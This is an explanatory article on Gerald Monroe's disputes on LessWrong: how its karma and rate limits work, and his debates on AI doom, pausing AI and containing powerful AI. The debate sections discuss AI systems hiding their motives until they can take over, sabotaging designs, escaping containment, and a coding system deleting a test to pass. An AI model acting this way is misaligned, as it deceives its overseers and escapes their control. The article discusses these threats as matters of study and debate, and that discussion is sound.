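# Gerald Monroe on LessWrong: his disputes over AI doom and how the forum responded

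## How LessWrong scores comments, and Monroe's record there

Gerald Monroe commented frequently between 2022 and 2024 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. He expected AI to transform the world, but he doubted the common prediction on the forum that it would probably kill or permanently disempower humanity. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site where he also commented, Monroe proposed to "engineer powerful and reliable AI immediately, as fast as feasible". He wanted to restrict models tightly to one checkable task at a time, with no memory between tasks, and to run them on hardware in known places. Many of his comments drew downvotes, and on three occasions LessWrong's moderators limited how often he could write.

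Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, after several years of writing about bias and belief on a group blog. His essays on reasoning, now called the Sequences, attracted the first readers and remain the site's core text. According to its FAQ, LessWrong aims to improve human reasoning and apply it to real problems. A small team runs the site on donations, and most of the moderators also write its software.

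Doom-leaning views, the belief that advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity, are influential on LessWrong largely because Yudkowsky founded it. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, and set up LessWrong as MIRI's property. His writing attracted people interested in both rationality and AI safety. The team that runs LessWrong also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a site for safety researchers, and everything posted there also appears on LessWrong. Users don't have to accept Yudkowsky's conclusions, but anyone who thinks the danger is unproven is arguing with many people who have read the case for it and expect their critics to have read it too.

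### Karma, agreement votes and rate limits

Users vote each comment up or down, and the result is its karma. The team asks people to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. Users have a karma total of their own, which grows with the votes on what they write, and a user with a higher total casts heavier votes. A normal vote takes one click. Holding the button down casts a strong vote. LessWrong's *Vote strength* lists the weights, of which these are a selection:

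| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 100 | 1 point | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 2 points | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 9 points |
| 100,000 | 2 points | 13 points |
| 500,000 | 2 points | 16 points |

LessWrong gives more weight to votes from users with more karma, so a comment's score reflects the taste of established users more than a head count would. Suppose three newcomers upvote a comment and one user with 10,000 karma strongly downvotes it. The newcomers add 3 points, the strong downvote subtracts 9, and the commenter's own automatic vote adds 1. The comment shows −5, although three of the four readers who voted liked it. The team defends the weighting by arguing that people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than new arrivals. One user recalled that it was also meant to keep a surge of newcomers from swamping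 the site's culture.

In 2022 the team added a second vote on comments, the agreement vote, so that a reader could reward a useful comment while marking it as wrong. Agreement votes do not count toward karma. Under the post in which LessWrong explained its automatic rate limits, one user complained that a factual comment first collects disagreement, and that later readers see the disagreement and lower the comment's karma too. Nobody in that discussion gave figures for how often this happens, but an author could plausibly lose karma this way for an unpopular opinion, even though the system was designed to prevent that.

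A rate limit caps how often a user may post or comment. Moderators can impose one by hand for any period, and they use limits in place of many temporary bans. Since 2023 the software has also imposed limits automatically, based on the sum of the votes on a user's last 20 posts and comments, excluding the user's own votes. In January 2025, a user with less than 2,000 karma whose sum was 1 or lower could write at most three comments a day. Lower sums brought tighter caps, down to one comment a week for users whose overall karma was negative. Most of the tighter caps applied only if several people had downvoted the user, so that one person could not trigger them alone.

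Because the window covers only 20 comments, a single bad one can trigger the three-a-day cap. A user who earns 1.1 points per comment collects about 21 points from 19 of them. If the twentieth falls to −20, the sum drops to 1 and the cap applies. The bad comment leaves the window only after 20 more, which takes about a week at three a day. One participant in the same discussion pointed out that prolific users collect some downvoters even when most readers like their work, so the requirement for several downvoters protects them less.

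Most limits do not apply to comments on the user's own posts, where they can answer critics as often as they like. The exceptions are the limits on newcomers and on users with negative total karma, and a cap of one comment an hour meant to cool heated arguments. Limited users can still edit what they have written, and another author can switch the limits off for a particular post. They mainly lose the ability to keep up a conversation under other people's posts, which is a substantial loss for someone like Monroe, who took part mostly by commenting.

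### The well-kept garden and the spring of 2023

LessWrong's moderators aim for what they call a well-kept garden, an image from an early essay by Yudkowsky. He argued that the better contributors leave an online community once poor comments crowd the discussion, and that a moderator who waits for undeniable misconduct has waited too long. On this view, a comment can count against its author without breaking any rule. In the discussion under LessWrong's *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), one participant said the biggest threat to the site was commenters who are not quite bad enough to downvote. Each of their comments looks forgivable, but the number of them does harm.

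LessWrong's moderators raised their standards in spring 2023, as interest in AI brought in many new users. Traffic had doubled in a year, and arrivals peaked after Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* magazine that a pause in AI development would not be enough and that governments should shut the work down. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, the moderators wrote that the newcomers seemed to come for AI and not for the forum's way of arguing. They announced that a moderator would have to approve new users' comments before they appeared, and that nobody could vote without a little karma. They also said they would review existing users and consider whether each one's contributions improved the site.

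The announcement compared LessWrong to a university, which does not admit everyone. Contributors were expected to have absorbed the Sequences, by reading them or by picking up the norms. The forum would treat some questions as more settled than the rest of the internet does, so its users could move on to harder ones. Standards were highest for posts about AI. A moderator recommended that anyone whose post had fallen short spend about 16 hours on background reading and then four hours thinking before trying again. The suggested reading for people writing about AI included *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe, and a response to it by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

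The moderators wrote that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and named groupthink as a hazard. In a draft FAQ for people whose posts they had rejected, they said they tried not to turn anything away merely because they disagreed with it, and that a critic would do best to attack the reasons behind a common view as well as the view itself. When LessWrong later explained the automatic limits, it made a similar claim about votes, saying that well-argued dissent usually does very well and poorly argued dissent loses karma. It also conceded that poorly argued agreement tends to gain a little. If that is accurate, a weak comment's karma depends partly on whether it agrees with the prevailing view.

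The new standards were written with newcomers in mind, but they also applied to Monroe, who had been commenting since 2022 and had written hundreds of comments under looser expectations. The moderators told him they were getting tougher on established users too.

### Monroe's votes

In April 2023 the moderators put Monroe's record at nearly 900 comments and nearly 1,000 karma, or about 1.1 points per comment. Since the 2018 update, every comment has automatically started with a normal upvote from its author, which is worth 1 point if the author has less than 1,000 karma. If those points count towards a user's total, about 900 of Monroe's 1,000 points came from his own upvotes, and other users gave him a net 100, or roughly a tenth of a point per comment.

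LessWrong's FAQ seems to support that reading, since it defines a user's karma as the sum of the karma on their posts and comments. The software appears to work differently. When users withdraw the automatic vote from an old comment, the comment's score falls and their own total stays where it was. So the better-supported reading is that nearly all of the 1,000 points came from other people, and that a typical Monroe comment displayed about 2 points, one of them his own. (Karma from any posts he wrote would lower the figure for comments slightly.)

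Monroe's average of 1.1 points per comment is positive but low. It is equivalent to one upvote per comment from a fairly new user, or one from an established user on roughly every second comment. The same average could come from ten comments of which one scored 16, one scored −5 and eight got no votes, and most comments on LessWrong get no votes from other people. The average therefore doesn't show whether readers were mildly pleased with Monroe in general or divided about him.

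The moderators told Monroe that his average comment was not getting much positive engagement, which they read as a bad sign, and that a karma total mixes up being good with being active. LessWrong users had already raised the second point in the 2018 discussion, noting that people downvote reluctantly, so anybody who comments often enough will accumulate karma. The moderators did not give Monroe a site-wide average for comparison, so it is hard to say how far below average he was, or whether he was below it at all. His own later judgement gives some idea. In April 2024 he went through the records of other restricted users and found one who averaged 1.02 points per comment, which he called "a little low". Several others on his list averaged between 2.2 and 2.5 and were also restricted.

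Karma totals also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of arguments. That same month, Monroe wrote that he now had a healthy margin of upvotes, which he credited to April Fools' Day.

His record on the Effective Altruism Forum was plainly negative. That site serves a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and it shares many users and concerns with LessWrong. A copy of Monroe's profile stored in October 2025 shows 65 comments and −69 karma, or about −1.1 per comment. The scoring is broadly comparable. CEA, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum, chose to rebuild it on LessWrong's code, and by the 

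 EA Forum's own guide a comment's score there is likewise the net total of its weighted votes.

On balance, other users took away about one point per comment if the total there also excludes the automatic vote, and about two if it includes it. Because 65 comments is a small sample, a few strong downvotes from veterans could account for much of the deficit. Subject matter may also have contributed, since the comments at the top of the stored profile are nearly all about whether to pause AI, whether an escaped system could be contained and how to win a race to build AI, the questions on which he and doom-leaning readers disagreed most. The two totals also come from different dates, so the gap between them does not show that one forum was more hostile to him than the other.

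Stored copies of LessWrong threads often lack the scores of individual comments, so it is hard to work out which of Monroe's arguments did well and which did badly. One mirror of the site shows his comments as "[deleted]", while his Effective Altruism Forum profile still carried his name in October 2025. The label would fit a deactivated account, but a mirror's label is weak evidence, and it is not known whether or when Monroe deactivated his LessWrong account.

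## What Monroe and his critics disagreed about

### Certainty about AI's impact

In a February 2023 LessWrong thread about whether the forum was wrong about AI, Monroe wrote that the chance of AI having little impact by 2100 was zero, barring an unrelated catastrophe. Here he was more certain than his critics that AI would matter.

Two users, lc and Noosphere89, objected to Monroe's certainty. No evidence can change a probability of exactly zero. Suppose someone gives AI a 1 in 1,000 chance of fizzling out, then sees evidence that is 100 times more likely if it is fizzling. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, their estimate rises to about 9 percent, while someone who started at zero stays at zero. The Sequences include an essay against using 0 and 1 as probabilities, so many readers would have seen this as a beginner's mistake. Monroe conceded part of the point.

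The objection corrects his number but doesn't change most of his argument, since a reader who replaced zero with 1 percent would make nearly the same plans. Lalartu challenged the substance of the argument by comparing AI with earlier technologies that had disappointed. That comparison is a reason to assign some probability to AI disappointing too, though it looks weaker now because AI has spread so widely since 2023.

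Monroe's answer scored 22 points, about twenty times his average of 1.1 per comment. The answers by jimrandomh and thefirechair scored 39 and 16. Readers did not downvote everything Monroe wrote, although here he was defending something most of them already believed.

### Myopic AI

Many arguments for AI doom involve a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it expects to win. Such a system must give up something now for a larger gain later. Monroe argued that real systems are myopic, meaning that they optimise only for near-term results, and so would not plot a takeover.

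He considered myopia ordinary engineering. On the Effective Altruism Forum he wrote that programmers already relied on it in everything from aircraft software to the largest web services, and that many alignment enthusiasts on LessWrong had merely rediscovered existing designs. He also suggested keeping a pool of models and giving each task to whichever could do it with the least computing power. A model with spare capacity for plotting would need more memory and computation than a leaner one, so it would not be chosen.

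Donald Hobson replied that a myopic AI can still be misaligned, or pursue something other than what people want. Short-sightedness therefore doesn't make a system safe. A coding system that cares only about passing a test within the hour might delete the test. But that would do far less harm than a takeover, and people would probably notice it quickly. Hobson's point supports a prediction of extinction only if some short step would be both rewarding to the system and catastrophic for everyone else, or if a great many small harms would add up.

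The weaker part of Monroe's argument is the assumption that systems will stay myopic. Companies have good commercial reasons to build software that can complete long projects. The pool of models helps only where a lean model can do the job, and the hardest tasks may need a model with plenty of capacity. Monroe's answer was to cut long projects into short pieces and check each one, so his case for myopia depends on his plan for containment.

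### Burden of proof

Monroe also complained that nobody had data on the threat from AI. He contrasted it with nuclear war, where planners can draw circles on a map of their own cities, estimate the chance that each warhead arrives and works, and add up the expected damage. Data also existed on the harm from nerve gas and from CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. If AI systems hide their motives until they can win, nobody can estimate the danger beforehand, and he did not see how policymakers could agree to a pause without such an estimate.

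Monroe argued that, without an advanced AI to test, people should judge AI by the record of all technology. He reasoned that estimates are more reliable when they draw on more examples, and that technology as a whole has a positive expected value, meaning that its benefits outweigh its harms when each is weighted by its probability. He agreed that self-replicating bioweapons have a negative expected value, but thought that putting AI in the same category meant claiming knowledge nobody had. He accepted that his rule could give the wrong answer, and told his opponent that "you may happen to be correct".

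The record of all technology is weak evidence about extinction risk. Suppose humanity has developed 300 major technologies and survived them all. If each had carried a 1 percent chance of ending the species, the chance of surviving all 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. At half a percent each, it would be about 22 percent. So even a clean record cannot rule out a risk of half a percent per technology, which would be alarming for a single invention. The record is also biased, because only a species that has avoided extinction can compile one.

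Monroe departed from the broad comparison when he discussed AI's benefits. In the argument over a pause, he said that AI differed from the technologies people had held back from, because it brought benefits so quickly and could let one country dominate all the others. If people know enough about AI to distinguish its benefits from those of other inventions, they may also know enough to distinguish its dangers.

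Monroe compared the decision to build AI with a bone marrow transplant. The treatment sometimes kills 66 percent of patients, but everyone who refuses it dies, so accepting it is plainly right. The comparison suits a person who expects to die of old age unless AI transforms medicine, but it suits humanity much less well, since humanity does not face certain death without AI.

Doom-leaning writers reply that people have to argue about some risks before anyone can measure them. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), the *TIME* article that brought many newcomers to LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote that people normally learn from their mistakes and try again, but that nobody would survive a failed first attempt at controlling superhuman AI. In a separate Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one user said that many arguments about AI risk are necessarily logical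 rather than empirical.

This reply answers only part of Monroe's argument. It explains why the lack of a disaster so far is compatible with serious danger, but not how large that danger is. The treacherous turn also remains hard to refute, because both sides expect AI systems to behave well for now. Researchers can still test some of the assumptions behind it, such as whether AI systems cross boundaries they ought to respect.

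By 2026, some US lawmakers were responding to concrete incidents, much as Monroe's view of policymaking would suggest. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi described the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models or cut off customers in a crisis, which is much less than a pause. Lieu called the bill urgent and cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as a case of a model going rogue and escaping its guardrails. If that description is accurate, the incident is some of the data that Monroe found missing in 2023.

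### Whether a pause could work

Yudkowsky's article called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to track every sale of GPUs, the chips that AI developers use, and to set a limit, lowered over time, on the computing power anyone could use for training. He said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years.

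Monroe criticised the article on LessWrong, and a moderator later told him that he had failed to reason in probabilities in some of his criticisms. The mirrored copy of the LessWrong thread does not show who wrote which comment, so none can be attributed to him, but it contains a detailed argument about what would be lost by waiting 30 years and what the wait would achieve.

One commenter estimated that a pause would lead to between 1.9 and 3.8 billion deaths from ageing, assuming that only superhuman AI could extend lives. The upper figure looks far too high, since about 60 million people die each year from all causes, or 1.8 billion over 30 years. Another objection was that people would learn very little during a pause, because engineers learn from failures and nobody could study the failures of systems they were not allowed to build. A supporter of the pause admitted having no example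 of good engineering or good government without such feedback, but wanted to give governments time to work out regulation and spread it between countries. The supporter also suggested testing AI in virtual worlds with tripwires that would trigger a shutdown.

The thread's most interesting argument against waiting was that a pause helps only if controlling AI is difficult but possible. If control is easy, people die because of the delay, and if it is impossible, waiting only postpones the end. The reply was that nobody knows how hard the problem is, and that if control is impossible, people could save everyone by not building the technology. That seems right if a ban holds, and even a ban that eventually failed would give people more years of life. The argument against waiting therefore works only if control is very unlikely to be difficult but possible, and a ban would soon collapse.

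Monroe argued for something close to the second premise in a September 2023 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, which has its own readers and voting, separate from LessWrong's. He asked how a pause could even be possible. He wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union had signed treaties limiting nuclear arms only decades after the first bombs, and that those treaties had done little for people living in targeted countries.

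One user called Monroe's comment abrasive and arrogant, especially its last paragraph, and told him to search the forum or ask ChatGPT. Another user pointed out that this was not very polite either. The first user, who had not understood the comment's question, then admitted to misreading most of it while tired, but still found the last paragraph arrogant. That complaint had some basis, because Monroe had proposed his pool of models there and called it an "obvious" technical fix for the treacherous turn.

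A more substantial reply listed valuable technologies that people had slowed down over safety or ethical concerns. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. The list also included nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and human cloning. In China, a scientist who edited the genes of human embryos went to prison.

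Monroe asked in reply whether any of these technologies had not yet existed in any form, leaving people unsure it was real; whether any had lacked real-world data on its drawbacks; and whether any, fully developed, would let its owner invade every country on earth. He thought AI would let a superpower do this if it kept the technology to itself, and that every party to an agreement would therefore have an enormous incentive to cheat.

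The list shows that governments can hold back valuable technology for a long time, even when many people die as a result. One item also counts against his second question. In the 1970s, biologists organised a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because of hazards that nobody had yet observed. But the moratorium was brief and involved a small scientific community with little money at stake. Monroe's third question is harder to answer. Nuclear weapons are the closest example, since most countries have never built any. He said that countries without them needed allies who had them, which explains only some of that restraint.

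Another user suggested that moral disgust had done more than data to prevent human genetic engineering, and that people could develop a similar taboo against AI. Monroe doubted that disgust could explain why countries with different moral views had all refrained from it. He thought they had little to gain, because editing genes for intelligence would take 20 or 30 years to produce benefits and each undetected error could leave a child with lifelong disabilities. The other user replied that some moral reactions, such as those against murder and rape, are nearly universal. Monroe pointed out that murder rates vary widely and that police in some places tolerate killings between gangs. Elsewhere on the forum, he recalled the flamethrowers and gas shells of the First World War and wrote that he was unsure what taboo people would not break to win.

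His underlying argument was that a society less disgusted by AI would grow richer, buy more hardware with the profits and gradually own more of the world, until its rivals had to give up their scruples or fall behind. To show how quickly AI pays, he said that OpenAI earned about $1 billion a month from a model that had cost $68 million to train, and that a 10 percent profit margin would mean an annual return of over 100 percent. But those figures would give a profit of $1.2 billion a year, a return of more than 1,700 percent. He may have confused monthly with annual revenue, since $1 billion a year would give a return of about 147 percent. Either way, the calculation leaves out salaries and research.

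A taboo could slow AI down without being universal, and Monroe accepted that pauses and multilateral agreements could buy some time, depending on how fast the gains came. He thought that an agreement by only some countries would leave TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced AI chips, free to supply the others. He expected secret violations even from countries that signed. He predicted that the United States would never audit its secret laboratories, China would not check anything, and Israel would openly refuse to comply. This is a serious objection to an agreement that relies on countries to police themselves, but a weaker one to an agreement that controls the supply of chips. Monroe's own remark about TSMC suggests that such an agreement would have to cover few suppliers.

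### Containing powerful AI

Monroe's alternative was to keep building AI while limiting what any one system could do. Monroe argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 would be perfectly safe on a computer that could only print text to a local screen, so long as the text could not trigger commands on the machine. Similarly, a robot fixed to a mount can do many jobs but cannot reach anything beyond its mount.

Monroe would add software that compares each new input with the model's training data and shuts the system down when the input is too unfamiliar. The developers would already have measured how often the model fails on familiar inputs, so they would know roughly what risk they were taking. Some systems, such as surgical robots, cannot safely stop halfway. For a surgical robot, he proposed physical interlocks and restricted network links so that it could kill no one but the patient.

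Monroe thought the method would work for very large tasks, such as designing an airliner. The main danger in such tasks is sabotage. For instance, a model might hide a flaw that a later system could exploit. He would give the model thousands of comparable tasks and check every result for sabotage before giving it a real one. The model would have no memory of earlier tasks and no way to tell the real one from the tests, so it could never know when sabotage was safe.

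A critic replied that such guarantees do not work for AI, because the designers would need a complete model of the setting and of every way the system could fail. Monroe asked what "complete" meant and which tasks his restricted models could not do. His request was fair, since a general warning about unknown failures applies to any machine. But the critic's objection also had merit, because checking an airliner design for deliberate flaws is hard, and passing thousands of checks shows only that the model did nothing wrong that the checkers knew how to detect.

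Monroe and the LessWrong user Max H disagreed about how much hardware an escaped AI would need. Max H estimated that a single consumer graphics card could run an AI with human-level reasoning. Monroe asked whether Max H would worry less if a superhuman AI needed a large cluster of specialised chips, because an escaped system would then have almost nowhere to run. He ruled out spreading it across many home computers because the links between them would be too slow.

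Max H agreed that escape would then be a lot harder, but pointed out that a human brain fits into about a litre and runs on roughly 10 watts. He argued that it would be surprising if performing slightly better than a person took vastly more. Monroe accepted that people could eventually build hardware that efficient, and thought it was about 30 years away if chips kept improving at their historical rate. The brain shows that intelligence can physically run on small, efficient hardware, but not that a system running on today's chips could find such an efficient design for itself. Monroe proposed keeping the hardware for the most powerful systems in known locations and recording every power source and network link. By his own estimate, this would offer less protection as ordinary computers improved.

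Monroe expected some systems to escape containment, and wrote that people would use their reliable models to hunt them down. He thought this would be stable as long as people controlled most of the hardware and the escaped systems were only slightly more efficient than the ones under control. But if a much smarter system could find strategies that the restricted models could not match, a large advantage in hardware might not be enough. Monroe believed that the returns to intelligence level off, so that simple, reliable weapons would be almost as good as anything a superintelligence could design. He described this as an assumption.

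## The three rate limits and the reasons given for them

Monroe's first rate limit resulted from the argument over a pause. LessWrong announced tougher standards on 4 April 2023, according to *LW Moderation*, its index of posts about how the site is run. Three days later, while users were still arguing about Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, the moderators wrote to Monroe and limited him to one contribution a day.

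### April 2023: one contribution a day

The moderators' message said that Monroe commented fairly often, and that the votes and the writer's own impression suggested most people weren't finding his comments "sufficiently helpful". Ruby, one of the moderators, said that some of Monroe's criticisms of the *TIME* article had failed to reason in probabilities, which Ruby called a basic expectation of LessWrong users. Monroe was expected to say how likely he thought a danger was and why his estimate differed from other people's, not just that the danger might never materialise.

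Ruby's point about arguments of that kind is fair. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent already thinks it probably won't happen, so a critic who replies that it might not happen has not disagreed with them.

Ruby preferred a limit to a ban because it gave Monroe a chance to improve and get his freedom back. The message ended with "the rate limit is your warning".

Monroe partly accepted the criticism at the time. He wrote that his last few comments might not have met the moderators' standards, because the discussion of a pause had become heated and had brought him a lot of downvotes. But he thought he had argued as carefully as the people he was answering, some of whom claimed that a superintelligence could take over the planet within hours.

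A year later he was less conciliatory, answering that he had given probabilities and that the punishment had come before any warning. Nobody can now check the first claim, because the mirrored *TIME* thread doesn't show who wrote what. The second is correct by the moderators' own account. The timing also supports him. In its 4 April announcement, LessWrong promised a more detailed outline of the team's thinking within a week or two, but Monroe's limit came before Ruby's longer posts on moderation, published on 20 April and 11 May. However, the expectation that users reason in probabilities dates back to the Sequences.

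Raemon, the moderator who designed the automatic limits, explained that the team had been reviewing fairly new users whom they didn't recognise and who averaged less than 1.5 points over their last 20 comments. A moderator read those comments and decided whether to impose a limit. Monroe's average was 0.9 when Raemon wrote, and had been lower when the limit began. These figures included his automatic upvotes, so other users' votes had lowered his total by about 2 points across the 20 comments.

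That was well below Monroe's usual standard. If a typical comment of his displayed about 2 points, his overall record would have cleared the threshold, and only his recent comments fell short. This fits his own explanation that the argument over a pause had lowered his scores. Besides the score, Raemon objected that many of the comments seemed to contain more assertions than arguments and to be "kinda lowkey aggro".

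In his defense, Monroe counted 99 of his comments with more than 5 points, about a tenth of everything he had written, and roughly 380 that other users had upvoted on balance. A participant in the discussion said only one of his comments was highly upvoted. It had 55 points, and the next best had 22.

The moderators gave more leeway to established users, and Raemon's rough test for this was three or more posts with at least 75 karma each. Monroe did not qualify, since none of his four posts had more than 10 karma. Yet Ruby's message had placed him among the "established users" whose contributions the team was now judging more strictly.

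Monroe also complained that the limit had no end date and left him worse off than a newcomer. He considered it equivalent to a ban, because with a new account he could earn a little karma and then comment freely. habryka, who runs LessWrong, warned that using a second account to evade a limit was grounds for a permanent ban. Raemon apologised for not telling Monroe how or when the limit might end, and admitted starting a reply to his private message and then getting distracted.

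Raemon expected to soon limit every new user to one comment a day, which would have removed the disparity. Under the automatic rules LessWrong listed in January 2025, however, users with less than 5 karma could write three comments a day. Monroe's comparison with newcomers was reasonable, though in April 2023 newcomers also had to wait for a moderator to approve their comments.

### The form letter and Amelia's case

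Monroe later said that the moderators had sent him a form response they had used word for word on many others. He was right about the opening message. In a discussion of rate limits that spring, another user parodied it by repeating its sentence about voting patterns almost exactly, with a blank for the name.

Monroe also cited a user called Amelia, who had written a post about the restriction on her account. Raemon replied that the current practices were partly an experiment and partly a compromise due to poor tools. The software could not yet limit someone's posts without also limiting their comments, and the team would most likely have limited only Amelia's posts if it could. Moderators were spending a couple of person-hours a day on new material, and the amount was growing.

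Raemon then read Amelia's work more closely, found her comments mostly fine and lifted the limit. Raemon was no longer sure the limit had been justified, and explained that the message she received was mostly a template, with no strong claim about her writing. Amelia thanked Raemon, but she had already begun moving her work to her own website and didn't expect to return soon.

Amelia's case shows that the team sometimes rate-limited people before reading their work thoroughly, and that the standard message was poor evidence of what a moderator thought of a particular user. It doesn't show that Monroe's limit was also a mistake. Ruby had written to him about a specific set of comments, and Raemon stood by the limit after discussing his record in public. The moderators also had much less of Amelia's writing to judge, since her account showed only 24 comments.

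The discussion of her case led to one practical improvement. One user asked whether Amelia could answer the replies to her own complaint. Raemon was already planning to let rate-limited authors comment freely under their own posts, and wrote most of the change soon afterwards.

### The three-month limit

Raemon publicly announced Monroe's second restriction after discussing it with the other moderators. It limited Monroe to one comment and one post a week for three months. The announcement came several months after the first limit, and after LessWrong introduced automatic limits on 23 June 2023. It was probably made before the end of that year, because Monroe described the April 2024 restriction as a separate, third punishment.

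Raemon wrote that the problem was an overall pattern that made comment sections noticeably worse, combined with how much Monroe wrote, and that no single comment had been "banworthy". The complaint about volume suggests that the moderators had lifted the one-a-day limit by then. The automatic system had flagged him several times, two people outside the moderation team had complained, and members of the team generally thought he made discussions worse.

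The moderators would review his comments again after three months, and he would have to change his style significantly by then to avoid further action. Their main request was that he try harder to understand other people's perspectives and stop making false claims about what they believed.

The automatic flags were the only part of this case that came from readers in general, but they could not have produced such a severe restriction by themselves, at least under the rules that LessWrong published in January 2025:

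| Net votes on last 20 posts and comments | Downvoters required | Total karma required | Comment limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or lower | No minimum | Below 2,000 | 3 a day |
| −1 or lower | 3 | Any | 1 an hour |
| −5 or lower | 4 | Any | 1 a day |
| −15 or lower | 4 | 500 or lower | 1 every 3 days |
| −30 or lower, counting only the past month | 5 | −1 or lower | 1 a week |

Monroe had nearly 1,000 karma in April 2023, so he could have triggered the first three limits in the table but not the last two, however badly his recent comments had done. The rules may have been harsher in 2023, since LessWrong later narrowed the escalating limits to avoid restricting the wrong people. Even so, the moderators themselves decided to impose the weekly limit, and they treated the flags as one piece of evidence among several.

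Monroe also distrusted the flags, believing that another user had triggered a limit on him by abusing downvotes during an argument. He said he had complained to the momoderators and received no reply. His account can't be confirmed, but such abuse was possible. In the discussion of the automatic limits, one limited user advised authors to strongly downvote bad comments instead of answering them, adding that strong downvotes on a few replies could be enough to restrict someone. The moderators conceded that requiring several downvoters did little to prevent this when the target wrote a lot.

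Monroe responded to the three-month limit by saying he had carefully reviewed a year of his comments and could not substantiate Raemon's reasons. He called it a "3 month ban" and objected that a private message beforehand would have been enough, because he had been enthusiastic about the site for years and would have listened.

### Spring 2024: the experimental rule

On 4 April 2024 Monroe published a post asking why LessWrong had restricted so many people at once, himself included. The post received 63 points, although one commenter had predicted a negative score. Monroe thought the moderators had imposed a wave of three-week limits, because the periods all looked the same. His list seems to have mixed different kinds of restriction, because one person on it replied that theirs had followed an argument and lasted only a day.

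kave, another moderator, explained that the team was testing a new way of finding people to review. kave described the rule from memory: it flagged anyone who had received about five downvotes from users with more than 1,000 karma, on comments that were already below zero and that dated from roughly the past year. kave and habryka then went through the flagged cases, and habryka made the decision in each. They limited about 60 percent of the people the rule had flagged.

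Suppose a user writes 300 comments in a year, averaging 2 points each. Three of them fall below zero and together get five downvotes from users with more than 1,000 karma. The rule then flags the user, assuming that the five votes can be spread over several comments, as kave's description suggests. The other 297 comments don't count in the user's favour. A second user who writes equally good comments, but only 30 a year, would get half a downvote of this kind a year on average and would probably never come up for review.

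The rule therefore picks out frequent commenters, such as Monroe, as well as people who comment badly. It could also flag someone whose recent votes were good, as Monroe's were that April. He admitted to a "stinker" more than a month earlier, and a rule that looked back a year would still count it.

How much this matters depends on the review that followed. A moderator who reads the 300 comments in the example should see that the user is doing fine and take no action. The moderators dismissed about 40 percent of the flags, so they weren't simply applying the rule, but by their own judgement it had often flagged people who did not deserve a limit. kave wrote that the rule did not have "an amazing track record so far". habryka agreed, but still thought it useful, along with other signs, for drawing his attention to cases. He was satisfied with the limits on everyone Monroe had listed.

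When the software limits a user automatically, the user sees a message about the limit when they try to post. kave thought that users limited manually by a moderator saw no such message, and accepted that the team should plausibly have set one up.

### Whether Monroe knew what was wrong

Monroe had privately asked the moderators for examples of the comments that had led to the latest limit. habryka described a fault in his commenting but did not point to a specific comment. Monroe skimmed everything he had written that year and found nothing that matched. He said he could remember doing it once and had deleted that comment after another user objected. He asked readers of his post to help him find others.

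habryka disputed the idea that Monroe had heard nothing. The moderators had held three separate conversations with him, he wrote, and had told him that they did not think he was "breaking even", meaning that his comments took more from the site than they added. Monroe replied that nobody had ever told him this, and that he would have deactivated his account immediately if they had.

Another participant in the thread wanted direct evidence, so habryka pointed to two passages from the private messages of April 2023. One was the template's sentence about votes and unhelpful comments. In the other, the moderators had written that Monroe's typical comments, even those without downvotes, "aren't amazing" and that they were now tougher on established users who fell short. This convinced the participant, but Monroe still didn't read the messages that way and called the first of them "astonishingly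 vague".

The participant seems right on this point. The messages didn't use the words "breaking even", but Monroe was told that most people didn't find his comments helpful, and he could then write only one a day. That amounted to telling him that his contributions weren't good enough. He got the same message in public with the three-month limit. By April 2024 he had good reason to know that the moderators were dissatisfied with his comments in general.

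He had much less help in working out which comments were at fault. Over the year, he had been told that he didn't reason in probabilities, asserted more than he argued, had a slightly aggressive tone and misrepresented other people's beliefs. He could act on these criticisms only if he could recognise the faults in his own writing, and he said that he couldn't. Ruby's reference to the *TIME* article was the closest the moderators came to an example in the messages they quoted.

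The complaint that Monroe misrepresented people had some support from outside the team. In the same exchange, just after Monroe joked about AI killing everyone, the participant who asked for evidence told him it was frustrating that he kept assuming everyone on LessWrong believed the same thing about AI. This was a small instance, but the participant was prepared to take Monroe's side if the evidence supported him.

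Part of the trouble was that Monroe expected a rate limit to be a punishment for an offence. He had assumed that LessWrong worked much like Reddit, where he could stay in good standing by keeping his karma positive and doing nothing that would get him banned. He wrote that he had never heard of a forum that judged how much each contributor was worth to it, and asked whether the moderators had ever published an explanation. habryka answered with passages from the site's guide for new users and from the announcement of April 2023. These say that LessWrong has high standards, especially for AI, but they don't say that an established user with positive karma could be rate-limited because their average comment was mediocre. The announcement came closest, promising to review whether existing users' contributions made the site better.

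habryka also defended the lack of detail. He had spent many hundreds of hours giving people individual feedback and had found that it seldom improved their comments, particularly the second or third time. He made an exception for teenagers and people still learning English. He also thought that precise rules encouraged people to go right up to the line, so LessWrong had something closer to case law, in which earlier decisions guide later ones. He believed that moderators owed longstanding users an explanation and a chance to argue back, and admitted that they had not offered enough of this in the latest wave. But he didn't think they owed much more to Monroe, because they had already been straightforward with him.

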